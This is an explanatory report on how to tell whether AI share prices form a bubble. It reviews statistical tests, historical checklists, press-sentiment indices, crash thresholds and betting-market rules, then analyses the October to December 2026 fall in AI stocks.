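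They then tried to remove the effect of technology from real share prices. Using data from before each boom, they estimated how prices normally move with productivity, investment in information technology and the number of patents. They subtracted the predicted prices from the actual ones and tested the difference. For the dot-com years, the ordinary test had signalled a bubble briefly in May 1996 and again from November 1999 to March 2000. After the adjustment, it signalled one only from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI boom between 2020 and 2025, no signals remained for the index, though some did for Tesla and Apple.

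| Study | Dot-com bubble in the Nasdaq | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | Began in June 1995 | – |
| Basele and colleagues | – | Nasdaq and six of the Magnificent Seven, December 2022 to January 2025 |
| *Is There an AI Bubble?* | April 1995 to September 2000 | Six of 12 companies, but not the Nasdaq |
| Chen and colleagues, after the adjustment | December 1999 to March 2000 | No bubble in the index; signals for Tesla and Apple |

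If there is a bubble, the adjustment removes part of what the test is looking for. A bubble makes it easy to raise money, and companies spend some of that money on computers and research. Investment and patents then rise because of the bubble, but the test subtracts their effect. Chen and colleagues accept this. They regard a positive result as solid, since it remains after the subtraction, but a negative one as only a limit on how large the bubble could be. This weakness matters especially for AI because hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the negative result for AI is weak evidence. The link between technology and prices also changed during both booms, which makes predictions based on earlier years less reliable.

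Prices can also be tested against forecast profits. The test would look for explosive growth in the ratio of price to forecast profit. For technology companies, that ratio was already falling before the autumn of 2026, so the test would find no bubble in 2026. But the forecasts may be inflated, and a statistical test of prices cannot show whether they are.

### Checklists

Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch of the University of Maryland used history instead of share-price statistics. In their book *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), they asked why some inventions, such as aeroplanes and broadcast radio, led to bubbles while others that became large businesses, such as lasers and FM radio, did not. They identified four factors, which the table applies to both booms.

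| Factor | Dot-com boom | AI boom |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will profit and how | Nobody knew which internet companies would dominate their markets | Nobody knows whether AI developers, cloud companies or customers will keep the gains |
| Companies devoted to the new technology | Hundreds of listed internet companies | Nvidia and a few neoclouds in 2025, and Anthropic from November 2026 |
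| Novice investors | Many people traded shares themselves, some full time | Many people own AI shares, often through index funds |
| A story that investors share | The first company to become large will keep its customers | AI will eventually do most kinds of work |

Companies devoted to a single technology matter because they let people bet on it directly. Investors who believed in lasers mostly had to buy shares in larger companies for which lasers were a small part of the business, so enthusiasm for lasers had little effect on any share price. Novice investors matter because they have no experience of earlier booms to make them doubt the story.

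In October 2025 Goldfarb scored AI 8 out of 8 for an article by Brian Merchant in *Wired*. The scores for uncertainty and for the story are easy to defend, but the other two are more doubtful. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares at the time, and most of the spending came from companies with large older businesses. Paul Krugman's doubts that there is a popular craze also count against a full score for novice investors.

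A checklist can include things that price data miss, but the scores depend on judgement. Goldfarb and Kirsch also knew which past technologies had ended in bubbles, and this may have influenced how they described those technologies. AI already scored 8 out of 8 a year before its shares began their large fall, so Anthropic's listing in November 2026 could not raise the score.

### What the press was writing

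Journalists record investors' mood as it changes, so their articles might show a bubble forming. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, put the probability of an AI bubble at 97%. The figure comes from a study by Marco Grotteria, a finance professor at London Business School, and colleagues there and at Cambridge.

Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, describes how researchers used a language model to score articles from *The Economist* for signs of a bubble, such as how strongly the writer described speculation. The model read about 796,000 articles and scored the some 468,000 that discussed financial markets in substance. The researchers compared the scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries and used three statistical models with different weights to turn the scores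 into a probability.

One of the three models, which looks for a common trend behind the various scores, gave 97% for September 2026. For the dot-com bubble, Wilkins reports 94% in the period before the crash, while Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026) gives 92% at the peak in 2000. The Intellectualist's *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the other two models put the chance of an AI bubble at only about 40%. That is still far above the historical average. So the same articles can make a bubble look almost certain or less likely than not, depending on how the researchers combine the scores.

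The articles also end in 2013, according to Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026), and Sputnik reports that the researchers extrapolated the index to September 2026. The comparison between 97% for AI and 94% for the dot-com boom is therefore much weaker than it looks, because only the dot-com figure is based on what *The Economist* wrote at the time.

The study's most useful finding may be that the press overestimates the risk of a crash. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major crash within six months, about three and a half times the actual rate of 5.7%. Grotteria says the press "cries wolf all the time", so the researchers look at whether journalists are more worried than usual. According to Sputnik, a crash eventually followed whenever the index rose above 40% to 50%.

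Reports of the index's accuracy differ. CFi.CN's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) reports that it correctly identified 74% of bubble periods, but Techkoll reports that it was right in 74% of comparisons. If each comparison pairs a bubble period with an ordinary one, guessing would be right half the time, and 74% would be a moderate success. CFi.CN also reports that the index reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next twelve months by 11%, a real improvement that still leaves most of the error.

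The headline on London Business School's page goes further than the research. The 97% figure is the estimated chance that AI shares were in a bubble in September 2026, but as The Intellectualist points out, none of the study's figures measures the chance of an imminent crash.

### Higher odds, but no date

*Bubbles for Fama* shows that it is much harder to predict when a crash will come than whether it will. In nine of the 21 crashes, prices started to fall within three months of the test being met, and investors had lost 41% after a year. In the other 12, investors were still 22% ahead after a year. After two years, the losses were 49% in the first group and 37% in the second. A short seller who acted at the first signal would eventually have been right in all 21 cases, but in most of them only after a year of losses.

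The tests for explosive growth also have a built-in delay. To avoid false alarms, Sarkar and Wells declare a bubble only after the signal has lasted two months, and they wait a month before declaring it over. Their method dates the end of the dot-com bubble to September 2000, six months after the peak.

It may be impossible to reliably predict when a bubble will burst, because investors would sell as soon as they trusted the predicted date, and the crash would come early. A warning that gives only the odds of a crash can stay accurate for longer because investors don't know when to act on it.

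Individual shares are no easier to judge. Greenwood and Christian Stolborg studied 5,306 cases since 1980 in which an American share doubled within a year, became very expensive relative to sales or assets, and then lost at least half its value within two years. According to Evidence Investor, their findings challenge the assumption that bubbles are obvious before they burst. In *If people talk about a bubble, it’s unlikely to crash soon*, Klement concludes from the same work that even an investor certain of a bubble should not expect prices to collapse soon.

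Some investors therefore look for signs that appear only near the top. The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* examined jumps in Google searches for fashionable investments, on the theory that a bubble attracts the most amateurs just before it bursts. GMO (2026), an investment firm that considers AI a bubble, watches for three changes: the most speculative shares collapse, shares of solid companies do much better than the rest, and the market's rise usually slows. In January 2026 it wrote that these signs were "not yet evident", and AI shares did not begin their large fall until October. The firm was right to wait, but two of its three signs involve falling share prices, so they can appear only after some investors have lost money.

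## When a fall in prices counts as a bursting

Investors call a fall in share prices of at least 10% from a recent high a correction, and a fall of at least 20% a bear market. Both thresholds are conventions based on round numbers. In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, the Nasdaq Composite fell 24% from its peak and entered a bear market. The S&P 500 narrowly missed one, closing 18.9% below its February high, though the difference between 18.9% and 20% has no economic importance.

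Neither word refers to fundamental value. The table shows three bear markets that could happen to Harrow Compute, the fictional neocloud.

| Share price | Fundamental value | Fall in price | Bubble in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 to $37.50 | $50 to $37.50 | 25% | None before or after |
| $50 to $40 | $40 throughout | 20% | $10 before, none after |
| $100 to $75 | $40 throughout | 25% | $60 before, $35 after |

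Only the fall from $50 to $40 ends a bubble, and it's the smallest of the three.

### Thresholds in research

Mishkin and White (2002), in *U.S. Stock Market Crashes and Their Aftermath*, set the threshold for a crash at 20%, based on two falls that everyone agrees were crashes. The Dow Jones index lost about 23% over two days in October 1929 and 22.6% on 19 October 1987. They looked for falls of 20% over periods from one day to one year and counted 15 American crashes in the twentieth century.

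Mishkin and White still had to use judgement in deciding which falls to count. They left out the Nasdaq's falls of more than 20% in the early 1980s because prices soon recovered and Wall Street had no "folklore" about a crash. They included 1990 only because the Nasdaq fell 28%; the larger indexes fell about 15%.

In *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of the history *Boom and Bust*, Quinn and Turner (2020) look for bubbles rather than crashes, so they also require a steep rise in prices before the fall. Other researchers use different combinations of rise and fall.

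| Researchers | Rise required first | Fall required |
|---|---|---|
| Mishkin and White | None | 20% within a year or less |
| Barro and Ursúa | None | A return of −25% or worse after inflation, over several years |
| Greenwood, Shleifer and You | An industry doubles within two years and beats the market by 100 points | 40% from the peak, within two years |
| Goetzmann and colleagues, for industries | 100% within a year | 50% within the next year |
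| Quinn and Turner | 100% in under three years | 50% in three years or less |

Quinn and Turner add that new companies or securities must have come onto the market during the boom. They exclude the Dutch tulip mania, even though prices of rare bulbs fell by 90% in February 1637, because nobody floated tulip companies and the economy hardly suffered. They count twelve major bubbles in three centuries.

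The number of crashes that count depends heavily on the threshold. Only four of Mishkin and White's 15 crashes took more than 40% off the main index they used, and only the 1930–33 crash took off more than half. Quinn and Turner's list, which they don't present as complete, includes only three of the 15, those of 1929, 1930–33 and 2000. Mishkin and White accept that a bursting bubble must produce a crash, but they don't assume that every crash was a bubble bursting.

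### Why bubbles end

Quinn and Turner compare a bubble to a fire, which needs oxygen, fuel and heat. The oxygen is marketability, meaning how easily people can buy and sell the asset. The fuel is money and credit, and the heat is speculation. A new technology or a government policy provides the spark. Removing any one of the three should end a bubble, as it would a fire.

Money can run out because interest rates rise or lenders become cautious. Speculators then find it harder to borrow for new purchases, and those who can't renew their loans have to sell. Speculators can also leave because of bad news about future income. Many bought only because the price was rising, so even a small fall gives them a reason to sell, which pushes the price down further. Quinn and Turner say less about marketability, but their comparison implies that a bubble would also end if people could no longer trade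 the asset easily. That is the least likely ending for large listed AI companies, whose shareholders can sell within seconds.

If credit is still plentiful and speculators soon return, a fall may turn out to be a pause in the bubble.

### Seven falls compared

The first four falls in the table ended in a full recovery within about two and a half years. The last three are usually called burstings. The figures compare daily closing prices.

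| Fall | Depth | From peak to low | Back at the old level | Profits | Investment and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, 1987 | 34% | 3 months | July 1989 | Rose in 1988 | Business investment kept growing |
| Nasdaq, 2022 | 36% | 13 months | February 2024 | Forecasts slipped | Start-up funding fell by about a third |
| Nvidia, 27 January 2025 | 17% | 1 day | June 2025 | Forecasts barely changed | Hyperscalers raised their spending plans |
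| S&P 500, April 2025 | 19% | 7 weeks | June 2025 | Forecasts slipped slightly | Spending on AI kept rising |
| Dow Jones, 1929 | 89% | 34 months | November 1954 | American companies as a whole made a loss in 1932 | Private investment fell by more than 80%, and thousands of banks failed |
| Nikkei (Japan), 1990 | 82% | 19 years | February 2024 | Fell for several years | Large financial firms failed in 1997 and 1998 |
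| Nasdaq, 2000 | 78% | 31 months | April 2015 | S&P 500 profits roughly halved in 2001 | Technology investment collapsed, and many internet and telecom companies failed |

The burstings were much deeper than the 1987 fall, but that was not obvious at first. Three months after their peaks, the Nikkei in 1990 and the Nasdaq in 2000 were each down 23%, less than the S&P 500's 27% fall in 1987, which soon reversed. Early depth was therefore a poor guide, and so was speed. *Stock Market Crashes*, a paper from Stanford's business school, puts the loss in October 1987 at about 30% in four trading days, faster than anything in 2000.

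A partial recovery can also make a fall look finished when it isn't. The Dow lost almost half its value in the autumn of 1929, regained about half of that loss by April 1930, and then fell by more than 80%. Mishkin and White treat this as two separate crashes, but investors who bought in September 1929 and held were at a loss throughout.

The clearest difference between the burstings and the falls that soon reversed is in profits, which held up in those falls but collapsed or shrank for years in the burstings. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) estimates that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. That revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to also cover the data centres planned for the next two years. AI profits could therefore hold up for some time after a fall in share prices and still disappoint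 later.

Most large falls in the American market have eventually reversed. Goetzmann and colleagues found 154 months since 1792 in which share prices were at least 20% lower than three years before. The market recovered the whole loss within five years in 95 of these cases and fell by another 20% in only three. Further large losses were more common in the first year after a rapid fall. Of 47 cases in which prices fell by at least 30% in a year, 13 were followed by another fall of that size within the next year and only seven by a full recovery. Many of the cases overlap, so they come from far fewer separate events, and a single industry such as AI may recover less reliably than the whole market.

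### The British railways

In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman (2026) calls the end of a boom a "Wile E. Coyote moment", after the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he looks down. Investors and lenders suddenly notice that nothing supports the price. Some booms end this suddenly, but British railway shares in the 1840s took almost five years to reach their low.

Railway share prices roughly doubled between early 1843 and their peak in August 1845. By the spring of 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their value, an average fall of about 21% a year. The decline included a panic in October 1845 and several partial recoveries.

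The way railways raised money helps explain why prices took so long to fall. An investor might pay a £2 deposit for a £20 share and owe the other £18, which the company could demand in instalments as it built the line. Many people had bought more shares than they could pay for in full, expecting to sell before the demands arrived. When the demands came, they often raised the cash by selling other railway shares, so each stage of construction brought new sellers. Meanwhile, the new lines competed with the old ones for passengers, and dividends were lower than investors had hoped.

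Spending on new railway lines kept growing after share prices peaked. It reached its height in 1847, at about 7% of the country's yearly output, when share prices were already well below their peak. Quinn and Turner date the mania to 1844–6, so by their dates it ended before construction peaked.

### Five criteria and the cases that break them

Accounts of past burstings mostly rely on five features, each of which has exceptions: prices fall a long way, the fall lasts a long time, people abandon the story that justified the boom, new funding ends, and some of the companies that depended on that funding fail.

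The depth of a fall is the easiest criterion to measure. Gildea studied about 200 booms in technologies that needed a lot of construction, and found that three in four ended in a bust. The median fall in share prices was 58% within three years of the peak. But the Dow also fell 41% between 1919 and 1921, and the S&P 500 fell 46% in 1973 and 1974, when oil prices and inflation jumped. Quinn and Turner's list of bubbles includes neither episode. Mackintosh (2026), in *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, lists technology companies whose shares had fallen about as far by November 2026 as they had by the end of 2000. Intel, for example, was down 64% in 2026 and 60% in 2000. He concludes that one could not tell from these figures alone which fall was a burst bubble.

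A long fall is better evidence of a bursting, but a market can stay down for ordinary reasons. The S&P 500 took about seven and a half years to regain its high of January 1973, slightly longer than it took after the dot-com crash. Prices can also recover quickly after what looked like a bursting. Bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value in the year after December 2017, and many people declared the bubble over, but it was back at its old peak within three years.

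Investors in a boom usually hold a broad belief about what a technology will do and a narrower one about how companies will make money from it. Prices can collapse even if investors lose only the narrower belief. In 2002, they still believed that the internet would change the economy, but no longer that a company should lose money for years to become the largest in its market. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "dashed expectations", in which the technology does less for the economy than investors had hoped, and a profitability bust, in which the technology works but its makers can't charge enough for it.

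Missed deadlines also don't easily discredit a story. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a study of 914 AI companies, collected 95 dated promises about self-driving cars and found that companies had kept only six. It describes optimistic timetables as a way to raise money. A company that misses one date can announce another.

A lack of new funding ended the American railway boom of the early 1870s. Railway companies tried to sell more bonds than investors wanted, many went bankrupt, and they brought down one of New York's largest banks. British railways were the exception, because shareholders had already promised the money and construction continued in 1846 and 1847, after share prices had peaked. Hyperscalers' leases and purchase contracts could similarly keep spending going after a fall in prices, so rising capital spending in the following year would be weak evidence that the AI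 boom had survived.

Company failures are the most visible sign, but they may come very late. Japanese share prices peaked at the end of 1989, and the broker Yamaichi Securities did not fail until 1997. In the meantime, banks kept lending to companies that could not repay them, partly to avoid admitting their own losses. A takeover by a stronger company can also hide a failure. Huxiu finds that this has happened to 60% to 80% of failed AI companies over the past forty years.

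Recession is sometimes a sixth criterion. Mackintosh calls it a big difference so far between the dot-com bust and the 2026 fall in prices. But Barro and Ursúa (2009), in *Stock-Market Crashes and Depressions*, examined 195 crashes in 25 countries and found that only 30% came with a fall of at least 10% in economic output or consumption. When there was no war, the share was 20%. Milder recessions are more common. Only about half of Quinn and Turner's twelve major bubbles led to a financial crisis. A bubble can burst without causing a recession, because recession is a measure of the damage from a bursting, and that damage depends heavily on who has borrowed.

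The depth of a fall can be measured daily and funding quarterly, but failures and persistence can be judged only after years. A judgement made in the first few months therefore rests mostly on depth, the criterion that was worst at distinguishing 1987 from 1990 and 2000.

### Flat prices, single failures and outside shocks

A bubble can end without any fall in price. Suppose a share trades at 40 times profit when 20 times would be reasonable. If profit grows by 15% a year and the price stays the same, the ratio drops to 20 in five years. Investors who wanted a return of 8% a year needed the price to rise by 47% over that time, less any dividends, so they overpaid. Something similar happened to the retailer Walmart, whose share price was lower at the end of 2011 than at the end of 1999, although its yearly profit had nearly tripled.

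A standstill in prices wouldn't count as a bursting, since lenders would have no sudden losses and nobody would be forced to sell. But with inflation of 3% a year, a price that stays flat for five years loses about 14% of its buying power.

One company can also collapse while the rest of its industry grows. Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, sought bankruptcy protection in October 2026, two years after Google paid $2.7 billion in a licensing deal and hired away its founders. Huxiu notes that Anthropic completed a record share sale the next month. Whole branches of AI have lost most of their funding too. Investment in software that automates office tasks fell by 86% in two years and investment in computer vision by 67%. But private investment in AI as a whole has never stayed down by half for long, because investors moved their money to other kinds of AI.

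EconoFact calls the failure of weaker companies during a continuing boom a "shakeout". Whether the damage spreads depends on how many others rely on the failed company. If Character.AI failed, its landlords and suppliers could find other customers fairly easily. OpenAI's failure would leave several hyperscalers with empty data centres and could cause trouble across the industry.

Outside shocks are harder to classify because they can lower fundamental value and end a bubble at the same time. Suppose Harrow's shares trade at $60 and have a fundamental value of $50. Interest rates rise, investors require a 9% return instead of 8%, and both the fundamental value and the price drop to $37.50. Of the $22.50 fall in price, $12.50 comes from interest rates and $10 from the end of the bubble, but a price chart shows only the total fall of 37.5%.

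According to interest.co.nz, bubbles rarely deflate by themselves, and outside forces such as a rise in interest rates usually end them. Evidence that higher rates caused a fall therefore does not prove there was no bubble. A better test is whether the fall is much larger than the shock can explain. If higher rates justify a 25% fall and prices drop by 60%, something else must account for the rest.

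Another test is whether prices recover once the shock passes. In 2025 share prices recovered within three months, after Trump suspended most of the tariffs, which suggests that the tariffs were the main cause of the fall. In 2022 interest rates caused much of the fall, but prices recovered while rates were still high, largely because investors began to expect large profits from AI. Some favourites of the pandemic years, such as the exercise-bike maker Peloton, lost more than 90% and had not recovered years later. The 2022 fall was therefore a bursting for some technology shares and an ordinary bear market for others.

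### Naming a bubble only after it bursts

Quinn and Turner take their definition from Kindleberger, who described a bubble as a price rise that "then implodes". Goetzmann and colleagues likewise define a bubble as a boom followed by a crash that reverses the gain. Quinn and Turner accept that nobody can identify a bubble with complete certainty until afterwards.

If a bubble is defined as a rise in prices followed by a crash, then all bubbles burst by definition. A boom that never crashed would not count as a bubble, so the claim that all bubbles burst can't help predict whether AI shares will crash. The definition also covers cases that many economists would exclude. For example, investors might bid up an industry's shares to a price justified by the information they had, and a war might then destroy its factories. The shares would crash even though nobody had overpaid.

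Historians have good reasons to accept this. They can measure price changes in 1720 or 1845, but they might never agree on what a reasonable investor should have paid. The definition works well for studying the damage that collapses do. But it misleads when people estimate the odds that a current boom will collapse from a list of burst bubbles instead of a list of all booms, like the 40 in *Bubbles for Fama* or Gildea's 200.

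The investor Jeremy Grantham uses a definition that doesn't require a bubble to burst. In *Valuing AI*, Grantham (2026) says that his firm, GMO, has always called an asset a bubble when its price, after inflation, is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. If prices followed a bell curve around the trend, this would happen about 2% of the time. The bubble bursts when the price returns to the trend. Among more than 300 cases, GMO found a few that did not burst, including oil after 1970, where the world had changed and the old trend no longer applied.

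The weakness of Grantham's rule is that someone has to choose the trend. A company listed in November 2026 has no past trend, and if AI does raise profits permanently, the past trend is the wrong comparison. The rule also does not help with timing, since Grantham thought the American market had already been in a bubble for a long time.

### Rules fixed in advance

People who bet on the end of the AI boom have to agree beforehand on what would count. Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* takes bets in real money, while Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* and *AI bubble pops in 2026?* use play money. *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) is a similar question that a user suggested. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Marcus) sets out a private bet between two acquaintances.

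| Rule | Fall in share prices | How long it must last | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Nvidia 50%, a fund of chip shares 40%, one of five suppliers 50% | One day's close | Three of six events within 90 days. The other three are a bankruptcy of OpenAI or Anthropic, a takeover of OpenAI, and very low rents for an older Nvidia chip |
| Manifold, before 2028 | 30% in three major AI companies, or a drop in venture funding | Three months for the shares | Three major news outlets call it an AI crash and blame AI |
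| Manifold, in 2026 | 20% in the Magnificent Seven, or 15% in the Nasdaq 100 | "Sustained", without a period | For the 15% fall only, major media blame an AI bubble |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 30% in companies such as Nvidia | Not stated | None |
| Remmelt and Marcus | None | – | Two of three: very low revenue at OpenAI, at Anthropic, or from Nvidia's data centre products |

A slump in chip shares alone could satisfy Polymarket's rule, even if prices recovered the next week. One of the five suppliers, Super Micro, had already fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak when the market opened in November 2025. Falls of 50% in Nvidia and 40% in the chip fund might therefore be enough. A takeover of OpenAI would also count, even at a price that reflected great confidence in AI.

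The rule can also err by leaving out large falls. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket's traders put the chance of a burst by the end of the year at 6%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) read this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade holds". But if Nvidia fell by 45% and the chip fund by 35%, neither fall would count, and investors probably wouldn't say that the trade had held.

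Remmelt and Marcus based their bet on revenue because share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Their thresholds soon became too low to be useful. Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue would have to fall below $8.5 billion, but it reached about $108 billion in the autumn of 2026, so even a 90% fall would not be enough. Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly reduce investment while subscription revenue mostly held up, in which case he would lose the bet.

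Manifold's rule for 2028 comes closest to requiring a lasting fall, but three months is a short time. In 2022 Meta, Amazon and Nvidia each spent more than three months at least 30% below their peaks, and all three later rose far above them. The requirement that the press blame AI would probably have kept the rule from counting this as a bursting, since most reporters blamed interest rates. But it also makes the result depend on headlines, and journalists tend to announce too many crashes.

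In Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date*, users disagreed about how fast prices must fall to count as a bursting. The question's creator settled on a fall of 35% within ten trading days. Another user objected that a bursting is a large drop over months that "stays low over years". Past crashes support the objection. The dot-com crash would not have met the 35% rule, since the Nasdaq lost about 27% in its worst ten trading days of 2000. The S&P 500 came closer in October 1987, losing about 31%, but it recovered in less than two years.

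One possible rule is that a fall counts as a bursting if the price is still down by at least half three years after its peak. Of the seven falls in the historical comparison, the Dow, the Nikkei and the dot-com Nasdaq meet this rule, and the other four do not. But the rule was fitted to those cases, so its success with them is not evidence that it would work for AI. It also requires a three-year wait. For shares that peaked in October 2026, it could not confirm a bursting before October 2029.

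## The fall in AI shares from October to December 2026

The S&P 500, the Nasdaq Composite and the Nasdaq 100 all closed at record highs on 6 October 2026. Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026), and the head of its rival AMD said demand for computing power still exceeded supply. Over the next six weeks the Nasdaq Composite lost 18%. By 4 December it had recovered about a third of that loss.

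| Closing prices | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Composite below its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,819 | 27,600 | – |
| 5 November | 7,354 | 24,315 | 11.9% |
| 18 November | 7,324 | 24,430 | 11.5% |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 22,618 | 18.1% |
| 25 November | 7,183 | 23,586 | 14.5% |
| 27 November | 7,298 | 24,130 | 12.6% |
| 1 December | 7,404 | 24,800 | 10.1% |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 24,187 | 12.4% |

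The Nasdaq Composite entered a correction on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 had its worst day since the tariff announcement of April 2025. Nvidia fell 9.3% and AMD 17.3%.

Prices partly recovered, but from 12 November the S&P 500 fell for seven trading days in a row. Good results from Nvidia did not stop the decline. On 17 November it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, when analysts had expected about $109 billion, and forecast $130 billion for the following quarter. Its shares rose at first but gave up the gain the next day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026).

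Anthropic sold its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day. Investors had hoped the listing would attract new buyers to AI shares, according to 凤凰网's *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The price jumped at first, but the wider market kept falling. *Nasdaq 100 Briefly Slips Into a Bear Market* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 lost 10.4% that week, its worst week since March 2020, and that an index of chip shares lost 17.1%.

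On Monday 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier in the month, and the company's shares rose 31%. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below $83 the next day. Despite another steep drop on Wednesday morning, American shares had their best week in more than a year, according to *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (Troise, 2026). Nvidia's shares had fallen by nearly half from their October record, but by 1 December they had recovered to about 34% below it, according to *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (Associated Press, 2026).

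The recovery stalled on 4 December after the report that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, were up 15% in Tokyo that day before falling to a 7% loss. Nvidia fell 7.8% in New York after a news site reported that the company would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts. Senators had also questioned Huang the day before about chips that may have reached China. Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

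### Was it a bear market?

The Nasdaq 100 did not close in a bear market, although some headlines suggested that it had. A 20% fall from its record close of 31,224.47 (dpa-AFX, *Aktien New York Schluss*, 2026) would have meant a close of about 24,980 or lower. *Charlie Bilello Flags the Nasdaq 100's First Bear Market Since April 2025* (Lange, 2026) reports that on 20 November the index traded as much as 20.2% below the record but ended the day 19.84% below it. That is a close of about 25,030, some 50 points above the 20% threshold.

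During trading on 25 November, the index was again about 20% below its record. It recovered before the close, according to Götz (2026), in *Schlussglocke*, and ended the month 13% below the record.

The Nasdaq-100's fall would count as a bear market if measured from its highest price during trading instead of its record close. EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026) puts the peak at 31,361, which must be a price reached during trading because it is above the record close. The close on 20 November was 20.2% below that peak, but investors usually compare closing prices with closing prices.

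### Five proposed causes and forced selling

News can justify a lower share price by reducing the payouts investors expect or raising the return they require. Other news may lower prices only by frightening people into selling.

Long-term interest rates were lower during the fall than at the peak, which on its own should have reduced the return investors required and pushed share prices up. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was about 5.28% on 6 October, 4.84% on 5 November and 5.02% on 4 December, a net fall of 0.26 percentage points. If investors in Harrow Compute, the fictional neocloud, lowered their required return by the same amount, from 8% to 7.74%, its share price would rise from $50 to about $55.

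Expectations for short-term interest rates did rise. In early October traders were reducing their bets on another increase by the Federal Reserve, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). By mid-November they saw about a 95% chance of an increase in December. Higher rates matter to companies that have to keep borrowing, but the change in expectations is a weak explanation for a fall of 18%.

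Limits on data centres could reduce the fundamental value of some companies, but not all. Several candidates who opposed new data centres won in the midterm elections. Fewer data centres would mean lower sales for chip makers and suppliers of power equipment, but existing data centres would become scarcer and hyperscalers would save cash. Share price moves on 5 November roughly fit this account. AMD fell 17.3% and the power-equipment maker GE Vernova fell 7.5%, while Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2% to 4%. The timing fits less well, because the Dow had risen 3% the day after the vote, its best reaction to a midterm election since 1982.

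Huang's departure affected both Nvidia's underlying value and investor sentiment. A new chief executive might have handled Nvidia's guarantees and its investments in customers differently, which could change future profits. But the 31% rise on Huang's return added roughly $900 billion to Nvidia's market value, which seems more than one manager could be worth. Nvidia accounted for only about 23% of the Nasdaq 100's fall up to 25 November, so even if his resignation had caused all of Nvidia's losses, most of the index's fall would need another explanation.

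The Associated Press attributes the sell-off mainly to doubts about AI profits, which bear directly on fundamental value. These doubts grew after third-quarter results showed that AI spending had turned cash flow negative at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon. But current demand was still strong. South Korea's exports more than doubled in the year to November, largely because of chips. The doubts were therefore mainly about later years, for which there is little evidence either way.

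Investors worry about debt because interest payments leave less future income for shareholders and because borrowers may default. This worry helps explain why Oracle and CoreWeave, which depend heavily on borrowed money, did badly on 4 December. Croucher interprets the sell-off as a reaction to how companies finance AI more than to the technology.

Some of the selling was a reaction to falling prices, and such sales are not evidence of what the companies will earn. According to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), Andrew Slimmon, a fund manager at Morgan Stanley, said that "so much fast money has delevered out of tech", meaning that short-term investors had sold to reduce their borrowing. He expected them to have to buy back in.

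Near-term profit forecasts cannot explain the fall either, because analysts had been raising them. By late November the S&P 500 traded at 17 times forecast profit, its lowest ratio in more than three years. Investors may have expected less growth in later years, demanded more compensation for risk, or stopped expecting to resell their shares at a higher price. Only the third would be the end of a bubble, and it cannot be distinguished from the other two by share prices alone.

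### The criteria on 5 December

None of the usual signs of a bursting was clearly present two months after the peak, though it was too early to judge how long the fall would last.

| Criterion | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Not met | Nasdaq Composite down 18% at its lowest close and 12% on 4 December |
| Persistence | Not yet knowable | Only two months since the peak |
| Loss of belief in the story | Not met | Investors doubted future profits but still bought Anthropic's shares |
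| End of new funding | Not met | Anthropic completed a record share sale during the worst week |
| Cuts to spending plans | Not met | Nvidia forecast a further rise in sales |
| Failures | Not met | No large AI developer, hyperscaler or neocloud had gone bankrupt |

The Nasdaq Composite would have to lose another 43% from its 4 December level to fall to half its record high. Some individual shares fell far enough to look like a bursting. Nvidia, for example, came close to the 50% drop in Polymarket's rule. The modest fall in the index offers limited reassurance, because the dot-com crash did not look exceptional in its first three months either.

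Investors' belief in AI had weakened but not collapsed. Many doubted a narrower claim, that the companies spending the most would earn their money back, which people also stopped believing about internet companies in 2000. But buyers of Anthropic's shares paid more than the company had estimated, even while other AI shares were falling.

Funding could change faster than the other criteria. When a share drops below its offer price within a week of listing, it becomes harder for the next company to list, and OpenAI may want to list in 2027. Croucher also reports that Nvidia now intends to be "disciplined and selective" about investing in its customers and backing their data centre loans. If Nvidia guarantees fewer loans, weaker developers will have to build less or pay more to borrow.

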